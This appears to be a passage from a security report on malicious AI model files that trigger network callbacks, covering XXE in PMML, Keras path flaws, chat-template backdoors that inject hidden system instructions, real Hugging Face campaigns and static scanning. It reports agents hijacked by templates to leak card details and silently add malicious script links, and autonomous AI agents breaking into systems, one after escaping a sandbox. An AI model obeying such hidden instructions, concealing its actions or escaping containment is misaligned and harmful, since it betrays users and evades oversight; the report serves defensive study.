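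ModelScan's flags also differ from the earlier result, in which it detected none of the attacks. It may have gained new rules after Zhu and colleagues reported the problem, or the two teams may have counted flags differently. ModelShield and the system built by Digregorio and colleagues, which monitor models as they run, both detected all four attacks.

### An LLM as a second check

Nabeel and Starov propose using an LLM to review models that have already passed ordinary scanners. Their method extracts the graph and its metadata, gives them to the LLM and tells it to act as a security analyst. The LLM first looks for operations that could provide any of the four abilities, considering their parameters and side effects. It then examines the order of the operations, decides whether the model is malicious and explains why.

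The order of operations can reveal suspicious behavior even when each operation has a legitimate use. For example, a graph might list the files in a folder, read one of them and pass its contents to a debugging operation that sends its output to an outside destination. A scanner that checks each operation separately could accept all three, but together they look like data theft.

The idea is plausible, but Nabeel and Starov give no figures for how many malicious models the check catches or how many harmless ones it flags. The publisher also chooses many of the names in a graph, so an attacker could choose names that mislead the LLM.

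The closest available evidence comes from a different task. Ali and Case had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 review records of system calls from 10,000 models that ModelShield had classified as benign. GPT-5.5 found one model with a hidden payload that ran an unexpected system command. It also raised false alarms, including one in which it misread an ordinary file check, with high confidence, as evidence of hidden code. These results support using an LLM to select models for human review, but not to approve or reject them alone.

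Nabeel and Starov recommend running any model from an unverified source in a sandbox, even if it passes both checks. TensorFlow's guidance gives the same advice, on the grounds that there are currently "no good ways" to detect malicious models.

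## Addresses in settings, metadata and chat templates

A model file can lead to a callback even if it contains no function calls or network operations. It only needs an address, or text that leads to one, in a place where another program will act on it. That program may be the parser that reads the file, the framework that builds the model, or an AI agent that uses the model. A person who reads the model's answers can also make the connection.

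### External entities in PMML

PMML (Predictive Model Markup Language) describes models such as decision trees in XML, a common text format for structured data. An XML file can declare entities, which are named abbreviations that the parser replaces with their full text. An external entity gives a file path or web address instead of the text, so the parser has to open that file or contact that address to get the text.

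*XXE injection in PMML4S parser via malicious .pmml model file* describes an XML external entity (XXE) flaw in version 1.5.8 of PMML4S, a library that runs PMML models, and in PyPMML, which makes the library available in Python. PMML4S creates its XML parser without disabling external entities. One demonstration file makes the parser read a system file, and another makes it send a web request to an attacker's server. In a separate demonstration, *PMML XXE PoC*, the parser fetches an external definition file and reads a local file, and the model still loads without an error.

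The same file may be harmless with another parser, because not all parsers follow the address. Python's standard XML parser does not load external entities by default. Following such addresses is an old mistake. *WS-2019-0065* (2026), an entry in the security company Mend.io's vulnerability database, records it in versions of the library pmml-model before 1.4.3.

Promptfoo's ModelAudit checks PMML files for both entity declarations and suspicious web addresses. The declarations are the better warning sign. An ordinary PMML file usually contains a web address that labels the format's version, and the parser doesn't need to visit it. A model rarely needs to declare an external entity, so rejecting every file that declares one should cause users little inconvenience.

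### Keras settings that point outside the file

A .keras file lists a model's layers and their settings. One layer type, StringLookup, converts words to numbers using a vocabulary. Its "vocabulary" setting can hold the path of a file containing the words. According to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2025-12058* (2025), Keras accepted both local and remote paths, even with safe mode on. It opened them with TensorFlow's file functions, which the advisory says can also read from cloud storage and web addresses. Loading a model could therefore make the user's machine contact a server the attacker chose.

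The advisory classifies this as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to send a request. The flaw matters most to organizations that load other people's models on their own servers, since those servers can often reach internal systems that outsiders can't. If the path is local, Keras reads the file into the model's vocabulary, and anyone with access to the loaded model can retrieve it. The contents leave the machine only if someone later shares the model or lets outsiders query its vocabulary.

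GitLab says the flaw exists because safe mode doesn't restrict outside paths, and lists Keras 3.12.0 as the fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2025-12058* (2025) rates its severity as medium (5.9 out of 10). That score is based on an attacker who is on a nearby network and already has some access. Someone who publishes a file on a public hub needs neither, so the score may understate the risk to people who download models.

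A second layer type, TFSMLayer, uses a TensorFlow SavedModel as part of a Keras model. The SavedModel is stored outside the .keras file, which gives its path. NVD's *CVE-2026-1462 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, says Keras 3.13.0 loads the SavedModel even in safe mode, which lets an attacker's code run during inference. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) adds that Keras did not check the path. Both advisories describe file paths, but TensorFlow's file functions also accept remote locations, so a path to an outside server may work.

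TFSMLayer makes inspection harder because a scan of the .keras file finds only a layer name and a path, while any network operations are in the other model's graph. Users who had updated to fix the StringLookup flaw were still exposed to this one, because version 3.13.0 is newer than the release with that fix. Digregorio and colleagues cite another flaw in safe mode, CVE-2025-9906, which let a model file use Keras's own code to turn safe mode off during loading.

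The software that loads the model makes the connection when it processes StringLookup or PMML, or follows an auto_map entry to a publisher's Python code. Monitoring that software while it loads the file should reveal the traffic. Chat templates can cause connections that this test would miss.

### How a chat template leads to a connection

Most chat templates use Jinja2, a small programming language with loops and conditions. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* notes that the template for Google's Gemma model is about 250 lines long, and that the software has to run it every time someone adds a message.

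A template's output usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever set up the application. Developers train models to give these instructions high priority. The publisher of a model file can use its template to add instructions to the system prompt. The chat window won't show them, and the model can't reliably distinguish them from the application's own instructions.

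A callback through a template takes four steps:

1. The user sends a message to the model.
2. The template adds a hidden instruction, either every time or only when the message contains a certain phrase.
3. The model follows the instruction in its answer.
4. Someone or something acts on the answer and opens a connection.

In the last step, an agent with command-line access might download a file, or a person might follow a link or run a command. If the model writes software, its code might open the connection much later, on someone else's machine. The model loader doesn't open a connection in any of these cases.

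Fogel's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (July 2025) describes hidden instructions in GGUF templates. *BadTemplate* (2026) also uses templates to insert instructions into the system prompt, in models that classify text.

### Tests on 18 models

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They changed only the template, not the weights. The change took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds.

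Each model ran under four conditions, combining a clean or altered template with a message that did or did not contain the trigger phrase. This design separates the effect of the hidden instruction from any effect of the phrase itself. The triggers were ordinary requests, such as asking for a precise answer, that users might well type on their own.

In the first experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. On 500 factual questions per condition, average accuracy fell from 90% with the clean template and no trigger to 15% with the altered template and the trigger. The altered template had almost no effect without the trigger, so a user who tried a few questions would probably notice nothing.

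The second experiment is closer to a callback because the hidden instruction told the model to include a particular web address in its answer, in one of three forms. No model produced the address without both the altered template and the trigger. The table shows how often models produced it with both.

| Form of the address | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Visible link | 90% | 39% to 100% |
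| Hidden in a comment in web-page code | 81% | 50% to 100% |
| Encoded as a string of letters and digits | 67% | 0% to 100% |

These figures measure whether the model wrote the address, and writing an address does not open a connection. A visible link helps an attacker only if someone follows it, and a web browser does not normally fetch an address in a comment. The experiment shows that a template can reliably put an attacker's address in the output a user receives, but not how often this would lead to a callback.

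More capable models were often easier to misuse. Among the Llama models, success with the visible link rose with size, from 39% to 64%, 85% and 100%. Fogel and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions more faithfully also follow hidden ones more faithfully, but acknowledge that they have not established the cause.

They also ran three of the models on four inference engines (programs that run language models): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Results on the other three engines differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5 percentage points on average. Each engine runs the template before the model reads anything, so switching engines offers no protection.

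### When an agent acts on the template

Two demonstrations produced a real network connection. In the first, Fogel and colleagues gave an altered Qwen3-14B model to browser-use, an open-source web-browsing agent, and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The template added its instruction when labels for card details appeared in the conversation. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, email, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. The card was fake, and the server ran on the researchers' own machine. In three other trials, the agent never reached the checkout and the server received nothing.

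The second demonstration used OpenHands, an agent that writes software. When the developer asked it to make an application ready for release, the template had the agent add a link to an outside script, which the agent did not mention in its summary of the work. When someone later opened the finished application, their browser connected to the outside address and the script sent their session credentials to the researchers. Because the connection came from the browser, an investigator who checked only the machine running the model would not have found the callback.

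These were small tests designed to succeed. Fogel and colleagues also used two standard benchmarks for attacks on agents, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, with 3,868 runs in total. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's task.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, clean template | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% |
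| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%. The paper concludes that altered templates "reliably hijack tool use", which fits Mistral-8B well but Qwen3-8B poorly. The researchers don't regard Qwen3-8B's lower rate as a sign of safety. In about 46% of the AgentDojo runs where the attack on Qwen3-8B failed, the model focused on the user's task and passed over the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it ran out of space for its reasoning. Whenever the attack succeeded, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction, so a user who read that reasoning could have noticed something wrong.

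Existing defenses against hidden instructions helped little. Most mark or filter text that reaches an agent from outside, such as emails and web pages, but the chat template's text arrives as part of the system prompt. One defense cut the attack success rate for Mistral-8B on Agent Security Bench from 83% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face. They published the scan results for one of them, and Hugging Face's scanners had raised no warning. They had already reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, said users are responsible for deciding which models to trust.

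### The November 2026 attacks

For *Trust at Inference Time*, a study for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson collected template data from roughly 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. After removing duplicates, he narrowed the set to about 50 templates worth reading and found none that were malicious, so for a time the threat seemed theoretical. *Canary*, an unsigned audit of 185,000 models, reports four templates that manipulate answers without running code. One of them inserts a link, but it came from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment.

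*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a report for the security project Malspark, gives clear evidence of real attacks. On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. By the next day, the five had 2,428 downloads. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, which means it found about one malicious repository in every 45,000 GGUF repositories. This rate excludes any attacks the scan failed to detect.

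| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two "uncensored" models | Three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model |
| Downloads by November 27 | 1,946 | 482 |
| Target | People who run commands that a model suggests | Coding agents with access to a command line |
| When the template adds its instruction | In every conversation | When the latest message contains a common phrase |
| Source of the attacker's code | The model file itself | An outside server |

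In the Mir2k campaign, the account uploaded its two models on November 22 and 24, each with a Windows program after the last tensor. Programs that run GGUF models don't read that part of the file, so the models worked normally, and their templates were still clean. On November 26, the account's owner replaced both templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. If the user ran the command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

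This first stage needed no download because the program was already on the user's disk, so searching the template for web addresses could have missed the attack. Tools that look for extra bytes can still find the program.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the program, called "ollie", stole passwords from the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers and targeted the Phantom and MetaMask cryptocurrency wallets. It could also record keystrokes, take screenshots and capture webcam images, and it mined the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer was idle. A scheduled task restarted it every ten minutes. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) adds that it could not read passwords protected by Chrome's newer encryption, and that ending its process would crash Windows.

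The callback came from this program, which gave its operator remote access to the computer. It contacted the operator through Tor, a network that hides where traffic is going, so a network log would normally show a connection to a Tor relay and not the operator's address. Most of the program's 11.47 MB was a bundled copy of the Tor software.

The timdedid campaign was more direct. When the latest message contained the trigger phrase, the template added a fake system instruction for an agent with PowerShell access to download a script from an outside server and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its effects are unknown.

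The evidence doesn't support the claim of more than 2,400 victims in the title of Düzgün's report. Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. A person could download a model without ever running it, or run it and ignore the strange command. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 received the hidden program without the template that activates it. According to KIberblick, the number of infected computers is unknown.

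Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but that did not remove the copies on users' machines. According to Faisal, the download count had reached 2,807 by November 28. KIberblick found that Ollama's public library still offered a copy of one timdedid model the next day, with 173 downloads.

### Why a restricted template engine does not help

Templates have also caused a more familiar security problem by running code on the machine. JFrog describes a 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-34359, that let a GGUF file do this in versions of the library llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72. JFrog calls this the only publicly known case for GGUF, but CERT/CC (2026), which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported another in April 2026. It said that SGLang ran templates without restrictions in its reranking feature, which sorts search results by relevance. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*,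 the flaw affects SGLang versions before 0.5.11.

A restricted template engine fixes such flaws by stopping templates from reaching Python's more powerful functions or the operating system. Without this restriction, a template could open a network connection directly. Several popular programs go further and run templates in an engine that doesn't use Python.

A restricted engine must still let a template check what a message contains and add text, because legitimate templates do both. For example, a template may add instructions for using tools when the application offers them. The Mir2k and timdedid templates used only these abilities. The engine processes a harmful sentence like any other text, and the damage occurs later in a different program. Scanners that look only for code also miss such sentences. Promptfoo's list of template checks for ModelAudit covers code execution and access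 to sensitive data, but not instructions aimed at the model.

Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing a downloaded template with the version published by the model's original developer. A line-by-line comparison should reveal an added instruction, but it will also show harmless changes, and many organizations customize their templates. Hodgkinson found that the differences in his sample were mostly matters of style or structure. A mismatch is therefore a reason to read the template, but not enough on its own to reject the model.

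The researchers also propose an automatic search for templates that add a system instruction when the user's message contains a fixed phrase. The timdedid templates fit this pattern. The Mir2k templates added their instruction to every conversation, so a rule that required a trigger phrase would probably have missed them.

ThreatRoundup recommends giving the program that runs the model a separate, reviewed template to use instead of the embedded one. This would have stopped the hidden instructions in both campaigns, although the Mir2k program would have remained in the model file, inactive. Users who keep the embedded template should check it again whenever they update the model, since the Mir2k templates were clean when the models first appeared. Limiting what an agent may do without approval also helps, because it can block a harmful command even if nobody has noticed the instruction behind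 it.

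## What an attacker gains from a callback

A callback can come from a pickle instruction, a network operation in a graph, a setting or an agent's command, but what the attacker gains depends mainly on what passes over the connection. A bare request confirms that someone opened the file. A request that contains data can send credentials to the attacker, and the reply can deliver a program to the victim's machine. If the callback repeats, as a beacon does, the attacker can decide later what to do.

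An invented example illustrates all four stages. A company rents a server with graphics processors (GPUs) to run AI models. The server holds a cloud token, a credential that lets its programs use the company's cloud storage. An engineer downloads a model file from a public hub, and the file makes a callback when the engineer loads it on the server.

### A bare request

The smallest callback is a name lookup. To contact a server by name, a program first has to look up the server's IP address through the domain name system (DNS). The query normally reaches a name server that the domain's owner chooses, so an attacker who owns the domain can record it. The record usually shows the address of the DNS service that the machine uses, not the machine's own address. The lookup can reach the attacker even if a firewall blocks the connection to the server.

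A web request reveals more because the attacker's server can record the time, the source IP address and often the name of the program that sent the request, such as a particular version of Python.

In the example, the attacker now has a time and an IP address. Public registers show which organization or cloud provider holds the address, which may suggest who is using the server. The attacker still has no access to the server or the token.

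A callback shows the attacker that a machine carried out their instruction, which a hub's download count does not show. It also shows that the file got past any scanner in its way. An attacker who sends a model privately can put a different address in each copy to learn which recipients opened it.

The information from a callback can mislead the attacker, because researchers also run suspicious models on purpose. A single request from a researcher's sandbox may look the same as one from a company's server.

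### A request that carries data

Code that can open a connection can often also read the machine's files and settings and send what it finds. Some of the most valuable information is in environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts, because administrators commonly use them to supply passwords and tokens. A request can also include the machine's host name, which may reveal what the machine is for. Even a DNS lookup can carry a little data in the name being looked up.

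In the example, the request now contains the server's host name and the cloud token. The attacker can use the token from another machine to read or change whatever the token gives access to. Deleting the model or disconnecting the server does not end this access, which lasts until the token expires or the company cancels it.

In November 2026, JFrog found a credential-stealing campaign that it attributes with high confidence to ARTEX, an AI agent designed to break into computer systems. According to ThreatRoundup, the campaign's code collected environment variables, including those of the first process in the container (an isolated environment for running a program). It also took any token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, and gathered details of the machine's processes, disks, network routes and GPUs.

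The code uploaded all this as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A write token in the code authorized the upload. The attacker therefore needed no separate server, and the traffic went to a site that a machine running models may contact for legitimate reasons.

An earlier attacker had also used Hugging Face for storage. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious package on npm, a public index of JavaScript software. The package's operator was putting stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets by April 2026. Anyone who judges connections only by their destination could miss both campaigns.

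The November campaign also shows how much a single message can reveal. The agent published a fake Llama model on November 24, and 14 seconds later the code ran on the agent's own machine, which became the campaign's first victim. The stolen data included the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. JFrog could see that the agent was running on GPT-5.4 through a reseller and was also operating a phishing server and a pool of machines for relaying traffic.

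The same account then published nine malformed repositories to probe how one kind of loader behaved. Five hours after the first model, it published the one without weights, which looked for a particular folder of models and for the settings of several database and messaging programs. According to ThreatRoundup, the target was probably one specific model-serving platform. If so, the attacker had moved from collecting whatever arrived to targeting a known kind of machine.

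### A reply with instructions or a program

The attacker's server can also send back a program, which the code on the user's machine can run. The model file then needs only enough code to download and start that program. Someone who inspects the file may find the server's address but not the program, which the attacker can replace or withdraw at any time.

Suppose the cloud token in the example only lets its holder read a few files. A reply to the callback could still give the attacker use of the server itself. A script could copy private models from its disk, mine cryptocurrency on its GPUs or look for other machines on the company's network. Some of those machines may accept connections from the server that they would refuse from outside.

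A reverse shell gives the attacker a live session on the user's machine. The machine opens the connection, runs the commands the attacker types, and returns the results. Because the connection starts from inside the network, a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it.

In its 2024 survey, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that about 20% of them opened a reverse shell and about 50% could hijack objects on the user's device. PyTorch models made up 95% of the total, and TensorFlow Keras models made up the rest.

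One of the reverse-shell models, goober2, was a PyTorch file containing a malicious pickle. Its code first checked the operating system. On Linux or macOS, it opened the shell in the background so the model could continue loading. On Windows, it kept trying to connect until the attacker's server answered, then started PowerShell. It connected to a fixed IP address on KREONET, a South Korean research network. JFrog later found the same code in other models, with different destinations.

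A reverse shell lets an attacker run commands on a machine, but someone still has to send them. To learn what the attacker wanted, JFrog built a honeypot, a decoy machine with fake secrets and the kinds of programs a data scientist would use. The decoy connected to the attacker's server, but no commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two more models with reverse shells, which also connected to a fixed IP address. Each pickle began with the malicious instructions and broke off soon afterward, so the shell would open before the user saw an error, which means a failed load doesn't rule out an attack.

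However, these two models would have worked poorly against people who downloaded them, because they were compressed in the 7z format, which PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open. A user would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours.

The security company Rapid7 found files on Hugging Face that used replies from an attacker's server to install a program. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes several PyTorch files from one account. Two were only 495 bytes long. Each contained a command that downloaded a script from the attacker's server and ran it without saving it to disk. The script checked the machine's processor type and downloaded a matching program.

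A third file already contained a similar script, which fetched the program from the same Hugging Face repository, so the first download came from a familiar site and only the program's later traffic went elsewhere. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files when Rapid7 examined them.

### A beacon that waits for instructions

The program in the Rapid7 case was a beacon that contacted its operator through Cloudflare Tunnel, which passes traffic to a server without exposing the server's address. A network log would show a connection to Cloudflare, which also carries traffic for many ordinary websites.

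VShell, at the other end of the range, is a ready-made command-and-control system that lets an operator run commands and transfer files. Its developer made it for red teams, which simulate attacks with the target's permission. Rapid7 notes that criminals and suspected state-sponsored groups have since adopted it.

An operator usually has to be ready when a simple reverse shell connects, but can leave instructions for a beacon to collect the next time it reports in. A beacon that runs as a separate program can also keep running after the user closes the model.

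In the example, the program on the GPU server contacts the attacker's server every hour and receives no commands. The company inspects the model and the GPU server during the first week and finds no theft. A month later, an administrator replaces the cloud token with one that has wider access. The attacker then tells the program to send the new token. Neither the model file nor the program has changed since the inspection.

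Other ways of delaying an attack leave more for an inspector to find or depend more on the user. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes hostile code that checks the date, the time zone or other details of the machine and acts only if they match. An inspector who reads the code may find the condition. Updating a published model, as in the Mir2k campaign, affects only people who download the new version. With a beacon, the attacker can decide when to act from a server instead of writing the condition into the code, and can send new instructions to every machine where the program is still running.

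An analyst can take the program apart to learn what it can do, but not what its operator will choose to do with it. The program's regular connections are still evidence that something is wrong, and monitoring can sometimes reveal them.

### Evidence of victims

None of the four cases includes a confirmed victim other than the attacker. The table compares them.

| Case | What could pass over the connection | Destination | Evidence of a victim |
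|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog's reverse-shell model | Commands and their results | A fixed address on a research network | None for this model, but users reported a related one |
| ReversingLabs' two models | Commands and their results | A fixed address | None named |
| Rapid7's files | A program, then instructions for it | The attacker's server or Hugging Face, then a Cloudflare tunnel | None named |
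| The ARTEX campaign | Credentials and details of the machine | The attacker's Hugging Face repository | Only the agent's own machine |

In the first case, several users warned that another model was dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. The model came from an account that JFrog linked to goober2's publisher because of similar names. JFrog took the warnings as a sign that these users were victims, but the users could also have noticed the code before running it.

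The evidence is stronger for the ARTEX campaign. JFrog found nothing from a real victim in the places where the stolen data was supposed to arrive, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories on the day the first one appeared. Researchers in the other cases had no comparable view of what the attacker received. They found the files and studied the code, which shows what a callback could do but not how many machines made one. Victims may also never notice a short connection, or may notice it and not report it.

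A breach at Hugging Face shows that the same gains can matter in practice, although it began with a dataset, not a model. According to the software company Elastic, settings in an untrusted dataset caused a machine that processed datasets to read or run something locally. The intruder then collected credentials and controlled the operation through public services, moving from one to another. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent carried out the attack from start to finish. Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

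Like the hypothetical GPU server, the dataset-processing machine routinely opened files from strangers and had access to credentials that were useful elsewhere.

### Tests and attacks

One objection to these cases, supported by good evidence, is that many of the files are researchers' tests. JFrog said in its 2024 survey that most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face were attempts by researchers or bounty hunters to show that they could run code. Some opened the calculator program, while others sent a request to a chosen server. Ali and Case's 2026 results look similar, since nearly all of the 41 malicious models they found had names containing words such as "test", "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept).

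Researchers also have a financial reason to make such files. The bug-bounty platform huntr offers up to $3,000 for flaws in model formats, according to its *Submit a Model Format vulnerability*. Someone who reports a flaw usually has to supply a file that demonstrates it.

The ReversingLabs models may belong in this group. ReversingLabs wrote that they "look more like a proof-of-concept" for a new method, and CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* contrasts a proof-of-concept with evidence of an active attack. The 7z compression also suggests a proof-of-concept, because it made the models hard to load by accident.

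Scanner labels do not reliably show whether a model is malicious, so a count of "malicious models" is a poor estimate of how many attackers there are. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that code inside model weights is not always malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face marks some harmless models as dangerous and misses some malicious ones.

The objection is right about the counts, but it is little help to someone who has just loaded one of these files. They see the file and perhaps a connection, and most of the available clues are ambiguous.

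Uploaders can give malware a harmless-sounding name. Ali and Case describe two of their 41 models as real-world malware, and both had "test" in their full names. One sent environment variables and machine details to outside servers, and the other opened a reverse shell. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) records 12 updates to the reverse-shell model in two days, which suggests that someone was still developing it. The model had 108 downloads but no confirmed victim.

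A callback's destination can also be misleading about who set it up. The callback address in goober2 was on a research network, which JFrog took as a possible sign that researchers were involved, but an attacker could have taken over a machine on that network. A related model's page told people not to download it, which suggests it was a test, but a program that loads models automatically would load it despite the warning.

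The code itself is a better clue to intent, though still an imperfect one. JFrog argues that researchers normally choose harmless actions, and that a working reverse shell to a real address goes beyond a demonstration. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* applies this reasoning to the ReversingLabs models, one of which had a name similar to those JFrog had found. But a careless researcher's reverse shell works the same way as a thief's, and the model's recipient usually cannot see in advance what the person at the other end will do with it.

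Even observing the connection may not show whether a researcher or an attacker is behind it. JFrog's decoy received no commands, which is what one would expect from a researcher who wanted only to prove a point, or from an attacker who had lost interest or recognized the decoy.

The tool does not reveal the intent either. ARTEX is open-source software for penetration testing, in which an organization allows someone to attack its systems to find weaknesses, but *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that criminals also use it. The phishing server on the agent's machine and the theft of credentials make the November campaign look like an attack, but nobody has identified the person directing it.

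A test can also cause harm. Even a single request, the mildest kind, gives a stranger the recipient's IP address and the time the file was loaded. A test that collects environment variables to show that this is possible sends real credentials off the machine, whatever the researcher intended. The ARTEX agent's first run, a test on its own machine, exposed working secrets. The agent that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a research sandbox at OpenAI, according to Elastic.

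The person who receives the data may also change. Ali and Case list 29 of their 41 models as still online in September 2026. If a researcher abandons a test model and stops renting the server it contacts, the hosting company may give the IP address to someone else. Later callbacks would go to the new customer, who could answer them.

A researcher can avoid most of these problems. *Gated security PoC artifact*, a Hugging Face repository, contains a file made for huntr's program. Its page says that the file is a proof of concept and not a usable model, and only the assigned reviewer can get access, so anyone is unlikely to load it by mistake.

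Someone who has unknowingly loaded a file that makes a callback can't be sure it was only a test. It is safer to treat the file as an attack, because even a test shows that the machine will run a stranger's code. For the company in the example, replacing the cloud token would be a minor inconvenience compared with leaving it in the hands of someone whose intentions are unknown.

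## Searching a file for addresses without running it

Running a suspicious file gives any hostile code in it a chance to act. A static scan avoids that risk by reading the file's bytes without loading the model. The simplest static scan searches for outbound references, which tests the file against the literal reading of the rule, that it must contain no addresses. A match means little until the inspector knows where it is in the file, because the same address could be a licence link in one place and a callback's destination in another.

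Promptfoo documents the network checks that the scanner ModelAudit makes. According to PyPI's *ModelAudit*, the scanner never loads or executes the model. By default, however, it sends usage data over the network to its developers, and this data can include the full web address of a scanned model. Some private download addresses contain a credential, so anyone scanning a private model should turn this reporting off.

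### From file to searchable text

A scanner must first identify the file's format. The extension is unreliable, especially .bin, because a .bin file can contain a pickle, Safetensors data, an ONNX model, a ZIP archive or raw numbers. ModelAudit therefore checks the first bytes. For example, a ZIP archive starts with the letters PK, a GGUF file starts with the letters GGUF, and most modern pickle files start with a byte of value 128 followed by a version number.

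Safetensors has no such signature, so ModelAudit recognizes it by its JSON header. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), the outside audit of the format, recommended adding one, partly to make it harder to build polyglots, which are files that are valid in two formats at once. The audit report is itself a polyglot that opens as a PDF and unpacks as a ZIP archive containing four more examples.

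A polyglot, a file that fits two formats, could pass a scan as one kind of model and then load as another. An inspector should scan a file as the format that the user's software will load, and treat any polyglot as suspicious.

The next step is to unpack containers. A PyTorch file is usually a ZIP archive, and compression changes the bytes of any text inside, so a search of the outer file can miss an address. ModelAudit opens ZIP, TAR and 7-Zip archives and passes each file inside to the scanner for its type. It also opens nested archives, but only to a set depth, because a small archive can expand to an enormous size. If the inspector has no password for an encrypted archive, the scan is incomplete and should not count as clean.

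A scanner that parses the file format can separate text from tensor data. In a Safetensors file, the header is text and everything after it is tensor data. A GGUF file gives the length of each piece of text just before the text, and a table gives the position of each tensor. The scanner can therefore report that an address is in the licence field or in a particular tensor, while a plain text search reports only that it is somewhere in the file.

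The scanner also has to interpret the text the same way as the loader. JSON parsers, for example, handle repeated names differently. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the official Safetensors loader rejects a file with a repeated name, while Python's standard parser keeps the last value and another popular parser keeps the first. If a scanner and a third-party loader use different parsers, the scanner might read a harmless value where the loader reads an address.

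### ModelAudit's network checks

Once the text is readable, the scanner compares it with a set of patterns. The table lists the network patterns in Promptfoo's documentation, with a likely source of false alarms for each.

| What ModelAudit looks for | Examples | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Web and similar addresses | HTTP, FTP, SSH and WebSocket addresses | A link to the model's homepage |
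| IP addresses | IPv4 and IPv6 | A version number such as 1.2.3.4 |
| Domain names | Names that resemble attackers' servers | The name of a Python module, which also contains dots |
| Networking libraries | socket, urllib, requests and more than 50 others | The ordinary word "requests" |
| Networking calls | urlopen, socket.connect, requests.get | Sample code in the model's description |
| Command-and-control names | beacon_url, callback_url, exfil_endpoint | A setting left over from a web application |
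| Port numbers | Ports that common or suspicious services use | Almost any other number |

An address identifies a possible destination, while the name of a networking library or call suggests that the file might be able to reach one. A port number such as 443 means little alone because the same number can appear for many other reasons, but next to an IP address and the word "socket" it is probably the port for a connection.

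Names such as callback_url are suspicious in a model file because a stored model has no obvious need for a callback address. Web developers also use the name for harmless purposes, such as the page to which a login service returns the user. The absence of such names is much weaker evidence in the other direction, because an attacker can call the setting anything.

### Chance matches among the weights

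A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, has 14 billion bytes of tensor data. Some of those bytes will form short pieces of readable text by chance.

If the bytes were random, with all 256 values equally likely, a particular string of *k* bytes would have a 1 in 256^*k* chance of starting at any given position. The expected number of accidental matches in a file of 14 billion bytes would be 14 billion divided by 256^*k*. The string ".ru", the ending of Russian domain names, is one of about 16.8 million possible three-byte strings, so it would appear about 830 times.

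| Text | Length in bytes | Expected accidental matches |
|---|---|---|
| .ru | 3 | 830 |
| http | 4 | 3.3 |
| socket | 6 | 0.00005 |
| http:// | 7 | 0.0000002 |
| An IPv4 address written with dots | 7 or more | 0.002 |

Each extra byte in the search string makes an accidental match 256 times less likely. About 96% of files containing 14 billion random bytes would include "http", but only one in about 5 million would include "http://". If each of the 3,273,389 repositories that Düzgün scanned held that many random bytes, they would contain an expected 0.6 accidental matches for "http://" in total.

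The number of accidental matches also depends on what the search looks for. Searching for 20 three-byte domain endings would produce about 17,000. Ignoring case doubles the expected number for each letter in the pattern, which raises the count for ".ru" from 830 to about 3,300. Requiring at least six letters, digits or hyphens immediately before ".ru" would instead reduce the 830 to about 0.2, but the search would then miss real domains with shorter names.

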